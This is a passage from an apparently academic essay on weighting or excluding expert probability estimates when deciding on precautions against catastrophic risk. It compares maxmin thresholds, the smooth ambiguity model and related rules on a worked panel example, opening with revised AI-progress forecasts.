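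Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts a great deal in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They drew on an estimate by METR to conclude that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

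At α = 0.05, a forecast with a likelihood of 4% is dropped only if some other member of the set gave the speed-up at least an 80% chance. Few people, if any, did, so the August forecast would probably stay. The evidence is also weaker than a benchmark score, because METR's figure is a judgement. METR estimated overall progress at twice the historical rate but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

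In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model but looked only at the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule to a single prior. They also looked for mistakes in the model, which could lead them to replace it with a different prior. If they do, the old model's poor fit will be little evidence about the new one.

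The threshold applies to a set of probabilities rather than to the person who stated them. If an expert has abandoned an estimate, the decision-maker can drop it without a test, because nobody holds it any more, and use the expert's current estimate instead. The new estimate should be tested only on later results, because it deserves no credit for fitting those the expert had already seen.

This leaves a loophole, since someone who revises after every surprise would never fail. The old estimates should therefore stay on the person's record even after they leave the set. How to interpret that record depends on why the person was wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September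 2026. Todd attributes the low forecasts to expecting the fast progress since 2024 to fall partly back to the older trend, and to misjudging how steady progress translates into test scores. Todd reports forecasting better after correcting both errors. This is a self-assessment over less than a year, but dropping Todd because of the 2025 forecasts would also mean losing the better ones that followed.

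A strict test on AI progress would exclude almost everyone. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when this would happen was about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

The revised forecasts cover the speed of AI progress and the size of its effects, but not the chance of extinction. A forecaster who now expects superhuman AI in 2028 might raise an old estimate of extinction risk, or keep it because it never depended on the date. A decision-maker who wants to replace the 2022 estimates therefore has to ask the forecasters for new ones.

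## Competence as a weight or as a condition of entry

Suppose a decision-maker has judged the competence of each expert on the eight-estimate panel. They can make competence a condition of entry, including in the prior set only estimates from experts they consider competent enough, and then treat those estimates equally. Or they can include every estimate and give each a second-order weight reflecting how far they trust it. Cooke's classical model does both, removing some experts with a cut-off and weighting the rest by their scores. With a prior set, the two methods can lead to opposite decisions from the same judgements of competence.

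### A threshold of reliability

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a condition of entry in 1982. They noticed that most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls than on one whose mixture they don't know, even if they put the chance of red at one half for both. The probability for the unknown urn is less reliable, which makes betting on it riskier.

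In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Weirich explains the procedure they built on this. The decision-maker lists every probability that their information does not rule out, ranks them by the weight of evidence behind each, drops those below a threshold and applies the maxmin rule to the rest. This amounts to comparing the acts' worst outcomes when there is no relevant information, and to maximising expected utility when full information leaves only one probability.

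Suppose the panel's least reliable expert said 50% and the second least reliable said 20%. The maxmin rule recommends the precaution, which costs 6 units and halves a loss of 100, unless the threshold removes both experts. The decision therefore depends on whether the expert who said 20% passes, and the margin makes no difference.

### Keeping the doubt as a weight

The best-known rule of the other kind is the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, derived from axioms about preference. The decision-maker works out an act's expected utility (EU) under each prior, puts each result through an increasing function φ and takes the weighted average:

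w₁φ(EU₁) + w₂φ(EU₂) + … + w₈φ(EU₈)

A concave φ rises more and more slowly, so a bad result under one prior counts for more than an equally good result under another. The weights represent beliefs about which prior is right, and the curvature of φ represents ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing which is right. In a working version from 2003, the three economists give the example of a manager who asks several experts about a venture's chances and already has a belief about how credible each one is.

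They also derive a convenient special case, φ(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, in which ambiguity aversion stays constant as utility rises or falls. Utilities here are losses with a minus sign, and dividing by α doesn't affect choices, so with α = 0.05 the decision-maker picks the act with the smallest weighted average of exp(0.05 × expected loss). An even chance that the expected loss is 0 or 20 units is then as bad as a certain expected loss of 12.4 units.

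| Estimate | Without precaution | With precaution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.35 | −0.35 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.38 | −0.33 |
| 6% | 1.35 | 1.57 | −0.22 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 2.23 | +0.49 |
| 50% | 12.18 | 4.71 | +7.47 |

A positive difference favours the precaution. The average difference for the seven estimates other than 50% is −0.199. If those seven share the remaining weight equally and the 50% estimate has weight w, the decision-maker buys the precaution when 7.47w > 0.199(1 − w), which means when w is above 2.6%. With equal weights for all eight, w is 12.5%, well above that threshold, so they buy it, although they would not if they used the linear pool of 10.1%.

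The threshold depends heavily on α:

| α | Even chance of losing 0 or 20 is as bad as losing | Weight the 50% estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a linear pool) | 10.0 | 16.7% |
| 0.02 | 11.0 | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 0.25% |

As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin, and any weight above zero is enough.

With α = 0.05, weighting experts is not simply a milder form of excluding them. If the 50% estimate is removed, the maxmin rule still favors buying the precaution because of the 20% estimate. The smooth rule rejects it, and would favor it only if the 20% estimate had more than 39% of the weight. But suppose the two worried experts each deserve 5% of the weight, and a threshold would remove both. The maxmin rule then rejects the precaution because neither estimate remains, while the smooth rule keeps both at 5% and favors buying it.

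### Penalties instead of exclusion

Other rules still judge an act by its worst case but make it harder for a distrusted prior to determine that case. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) adds a penalty to an act's expected utility under each prior before taking the minimum. A prior with no penalty counts fully and one with an infinite penalty is excluded, so ordinary maxmin is a special case. Suppose the six lowest estimates have no penalty and the 20% estimate has a penalty of at least 11 units. The 50% estimate is then enough to justify the precaution until its penalty reaches 41 units. At that point, its expected loss of 50 without the precaution counts as 9, which equals the expected loss with the precaution at the 6% estimate.

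Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, divide instead of adding. Each prior has a confidence level between 0 and 1. The decision-maker drops priors below a minimum level, divides expected utility under each of the others by the confidence in it, and takes the lowest result, so a prior with low confidence is less likely to determine the outcome. The method requires positive utilities, so utility here is 100 minus the loss. If the decision-maker fully trusts the six lowest estimates, the 50% estimate is enough to justify the precaution when confidence in it is above 55%. For the 20% estimate, confidence would have to be above 88%. These thresholds depend on the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 100 to every utility, for example, would raise the 55% to 79%.

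Neither rule gives a way to turn evidence about an expert into a penalty of 41 units or a confidence of 55%. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, adds that the penalties also reflect the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty. A large penalty could therefore mean that the decision-maker doubts the expert or doesn't much mind being unsure.

### When competence is badly measured

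A threshold can turn small measurement errors into large changes in the decision. Suppose the two most worried members of the panel have Ben's calibration score of 0.014, the other six have Ada's 0.68, and all eight are equally informative. A threshold of 0.05 removes the two, and the maxmin rule then leads to declining the precaution. Correcting for related seed questions raised Ben's score to 0.095 and Ada's to 0.83. With those scores, all eight pass and the decision reverses.

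If the decision-maker uses the same scores as weights, the correction raises each worried expert's share from 0.3% to 1.8%. Under the smooth rule with α = 0.05, the decision-maker declines the precaution with either set of scores. With α = 0.1, the decision-maker declines it with the original scores and buys it with the corrected ones. Weights reduce the danger of a sudden reversal but don't remove it, because a choice between two acts has to switch at some point as the weights change.

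The advantage is clearer when the precaution is divisible. Half of it would cost 3 units and prevent a quarter of the loss. Under maxmin, the decision-maker buys all of it if the upper probability is above 12% and none if it is below. Under the smooth rule, with α = 0.05 and the other seven experts weighted equally, they buy nothing if the 50% estimate has less than 1.3% of the weight, half the precaution if it has about 2.7%, and all of it if it has more than 5.1%. A modest error in the weight changes the size of the precaution, whereas a modest error in a reliability score could have cancelled it.

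Weights also give some protection when the experts whose competence is in doubt are optimists. In the cooling example, removing the four lowest estimates made the maxmin rule accept a drastic scheme that it had rejected. With equal weights and α = 0.05, the smooth rule rejects the scheme with or without those four estimates, because it takes account of every estimate in the set and the scheme is still very bad if a remaining estimate of 3% or 6% is right.

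### Who gains by exaggerating

Under maxmin, an admitted expert can secure the precaution with any estimate above 12%, and going higher adds nothing. The incentive is therefore to gain admission and to have opponents' allies excluded. Under the smooth rule, an expert can make up for a low weight by giving a higher estimate. An expert with 1% of the weight fails to secure the precaution with an estimate of 50% but succeeds with 66%. An estimate of 100% needs only 0.15% of the weight.

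Sceptics gain almost no influence by lowering their estimates further. Someone who goes from 0.01% to zero changes the difference in the table by less than 0.001. An estimate of zero produces a difference of only 0.35 in favour of declining, whereas an estimate of 100% produces a difference of 132 in favour of buying. Sceptics can gain influence only if more of them join the panel. When an eighth of the panel was trimmed from each end, eight new sceptics who all said 0.1% reversed the decision. Under the smooth rule with equal weights, it would take 18 of them, and under maxmin without trimming, no number would be enough.

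Larger stakes make exaggeration even easier. Suppose the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 units, the loss from the precaution is 60, and α stays at 0.05. If the panel consisted of the six lowest estimates and the 50% one, giving the 50% estimate a weight of less than one in a billion would be enough for the decision-maker to take the precaution. This happens because φ is exponential, and a less steep function would reduce the effect. But if a decision-maker chose α with ordinary losses in mind and then applied it to human extinction, the weights would have almost no effect on the decision.

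### Counting the same doubt twice

An analyst who trusts the 50% expert a quarter as much as each of the others should give that expert 3.4% of the weight. With α = 0.05, this is enough for the decision-maker to take the precaution. Suppose instead that the analyst cuts the weight to a quarter because of poor seed scores, then to a quarter again because colleagues think little of the expert. The weight falls to 0.9%, and the decision-maker declines the precaution. If the colleagues were mostly reacting to the same poor scores, the second cut mostly counts those scores again.

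If competence is a condition of entry, counting a doubt about an expert twice makes no difference unless it pushes the expert below the threshold. A different kind of double counting is more likely, because the size of the set also reflects how cautious someone wants to be. In their 2003 version, Klibanoff and colleagues object that a maxmin set mixes beliefs with attitudes to ambiguity. A decision-maker who finds the maxmin rule too alarming may raise the threshold until it excludes the 50% expert, and describe this as a finding about competence. They could then count the same distaste for the rule's caution again by discounting the remaining set's recommendation.

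Weirich would include the risk created by unreliable probabilities in the outcomes, so that every outcome of a poorly understood gamble has a lower utility. Critics raise a related objection, that expected utility already allows for risk. Weirich answers that the risk a person runs is part of what happens to them, so a calculation that leaves it out is incomplete. That defends the practice when the decision-maker then maximises expected utility. But someone who lowered the utilities for unreliability and then applied the maxmin rule would be counting the same ignorance twice.

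### Do the weights collapse into one probability?

Anyone who can weight the experts' estimates can also average them. With equal weights, the average is 10.1%, which is below 12%, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser declines the precaution. Someone who follows the smooth rule buys it. But they would decline the same precaution against a second catastrophe whose probability everybody knows to be 10.1%, because a well-understood mechanism produces it. Critics ask why anyone should treat the two cases differently when the overall chance is the same. Hill compares the difference to a failure to multiply, as if a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize were not worth the same as a 10% chance of it.

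The weighted priors reduce to a single averaged prior only if φ is a straight line. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the decision-maker then behaves exactly as if they held that prior alone. The justification for using a concave φ instead is that a 20% guess about which expert is best informed is much less reliable than a known 20% chance in a lottery, so a person may reasonably be more careful with it.

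Massimo Marinacci, one of the model's inventors, developed this reply in 2015. Hill reports that Marinacci separates physical uncertainty, the randomness in a process, from epistemic uncertainty, ignorance about what the process is, and argues that people may have different attitudes to each. On the panel, each estimate would describe the randomness and the weights the ignorance.

Hill thinks this defence undermines the model's main attraction, the separation of beliefs from tastes. If the weights fully describe what the decision-maker believes, including how sure they are, then nothing justifies the extra caution. If φ reflects their lack of confidence, then it represents a belief, though it was supposed to represent only tastes. In one of his examples, scientists confidently give a policy-maker a probability distribution over the possible models. In another, they have no confidence in any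 distribution but name the same one when pressed. The smooth model recommends the same decision in both cases.

Competence weights don't show how much evidence supports them. An analyst might give eight experts equal weights because they had performed equally well on hundreds of good seed questions, or because nothing was known about any of them. The formula treats both cases the same way. For existential risk, the reason would nearly always be the second, so a precise figure such as 12.5% overstates what the analyst knows. The reply to the collapse objection shows that a reasonable person could refuse to average, but it doesn't establish what the weights should be.

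More data could correct bad weights in some settings. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a new foundation and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that observation could reveal the true probabilities. A forecaster of daily rainfall can believe this, but it is hard to see what data could reveal the probability of a single event that would end all observation.

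### The risk of excluding the right answer

Weirich points out that a threshold of reliability exposes the decision-maker to what Gärdenfors and Sahlin call epistemic risk, the risk of excluding the correct probability. Raising the threshold shrinks the set and increases this risk. Gärdenfors and Sahlin encourage readers to think of a prior's reliability as its chance of being the correct objective probability. Suppose that chance is 5% for the panel's 50% estimate, 10% for its 20% estimate and 85% for the other six together. Dropping the two high estimates then carries a 15% risk of excluding the correct one.

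That figure does not distinguish between two very different mistakes. If the true probability is 20%, going without the precaution loses 4 units, and if it is 50%, it loses 19. A threshold based only on reliability ignores this difference. The smooth rule with α = 0.05 takes account of the large loss under the 50% estimate and, if the other six share the 85% equally, recommends the precaution. But keeping a prior with a token weight offers little protection. At a weight of 1%, the decision is the same as it would be without the 50% estimate.

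It is also possible that all eight are wrong. Then the right answer is missing even if the threshold admits everyone, and no weighting of the panel's estimates will include it.

Weirich also objects that Gärdenfors and Sahlin let people choose how much epistemic risk to run but force them to be cautious about bad outcomes, since the maxmin step is compulsory. He prefers a rule that the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952, which permits any act that maximises expected utility under at least one member of the set. With all eight estimates, the rule permits both buying the precaution and declining it, but if the two highest are excluded, it permits only declining. An outlier can therefore make a precaution permissible but not obligatory, so it matters much less which experts are admitted. However, the rule often leaves the decision open.

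### Higher stakes, larger sets

A threshold need not be the same for every decision. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposed a rule that takes account of how confident people are in their own probability judgements. He later defended it using the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in the decision. The decision-maker keeps nested sets of priors. Hill compares them to a scientific community with its leading members at the centre, all full professors around them, then all active researchers. A claim that everyone in a larger circle accepts deserves more confidence. A cautiousness coefficient assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes.

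Hill's argument for this uses an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A person might pay at most $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but more than 10 cents for the same bet with a $1 payout. An ordinary prior set implies the same price per dollar of payout for both. Paying proportionally more for the small bet does not seem irrational, and Hill proves that varying prices in this way does not expose anyone to a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

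Suppose the inner set contains the panel's six lowest estimates and the outer set contains all eight. If the potential loss is 1 unit and the precaution costs 0.06, the inner set may be good enough, and the decision-maker then declines the precaution under the maxmin rule. If the loss is 100 units and the cost is 6, the decision-maker moves to the outer set and buys the precaution. The stakes of human extinction are extremely high, so on this view doubts about an expert's competence have the least power to exclude that expert's estimate in the kind of decision this panel is meant to inform.

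The choice of set, though, depends on what counts as the stakes. If the stakes are the worst possible outcome, a small research grant on pandemic safety calls for the widest set, just as a worldwide ban would. If they are what the decision could change, the inner set might be enough for the grant.

*Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) applies the method to an insurer who must price a £100,000 policy against a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale. Ten invented models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%. Roussos starts with the best-scoring model, adds the others in order, and assigns the growing ranges low, medium or high confidence. One model was built for another region, so including it doesn't raise the confidence level. For moderately high stakes, the insurer uses the range 0.68% to 0.76%, which gives a minimum premium of £5,760. The weighted average gives £5,720,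 and the cruder method of doubling the average gives £6,440.

The panel's estimates differ by a factor of 5,000 and have no scores, unlike the ten models, which have scores and differ by a factor of 1.5. Roussos discusses harder cases, such as when one estimate is clearly the best but nobody can rank the rest. The decision-maker can then add the others in order of their distance from the best. For the panel, this would amount to trimming, and the 50% estimate would be added last. If nobody can identify a best estimate or defend a statistical substitute, only the full range remains, and even that may deserve low confidence. A high-stakes decision could then need a wider range than any expert supports, possibly everything from 0 to 100%. In that last case, a decision-maker using the maxmin rule would compare a loss of 100 with one of 56 and buy the precaution, whatever the experts had said.

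Roussos also concedes that the approach lets an analyst adjust caution in two ways, through the decision rule and through the cautiousness coefficient, and that nobody yet knows how to set one in light of the other. An analyst could easily use both to add caution for the same reason.

### How much each use needs to know

A condition of entry requires less detail than a weight. Hill notes that his nested sets need only an order, such as "I am more confident in this judgement than in that one", and that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's ranking likewise uses only the order of its reliability scores. Experts find such comparisons much easier to give than numbers. To decide on the precaution, the decision-maker has to judge only the two people who said 20% and 50%, whereas the smooth model needs eight weights and a value for α.

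But excluding an expert requires good grounds, because it removes their estimate completely, whereas a rough weight can still be useful. With α = 0.05, the decision-maker only needs to know whether the 50% expert deserves less than about a fifth of the weight each colleague gets, not whether that expert deserves 5% of the total or 15%. The substitutes for a track record don't come close to justifying such a steep discount. A test that picks the better of two forecasters 57% of the time justified a split of 54% to 46%, and even that depended on an assumed gap in skill between them. Using the same test as a condition of entry would mean excluding one of the two.

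The value of α matters more than any plausible adjustment to the weights, and evidence about the experts has no bearing on it. Under the smooth rule with equal weights, a decision-maker buys the precaution at any α above about 0.009, which is very mild ambiguity aversion, but declines it with no ambiguity aversion. A decision-maker who wants weights should therefore choose α first, using decisions where nobody's reputation is at stake, and check that it still gives tolerable answers when the losses are far larger.

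Entry conditions work better than weights for matters of fact, such as whether an expert made a typing error or answered about the wrong event. An analyst can establish these by asking the expert, and no weight would correct the mistake.
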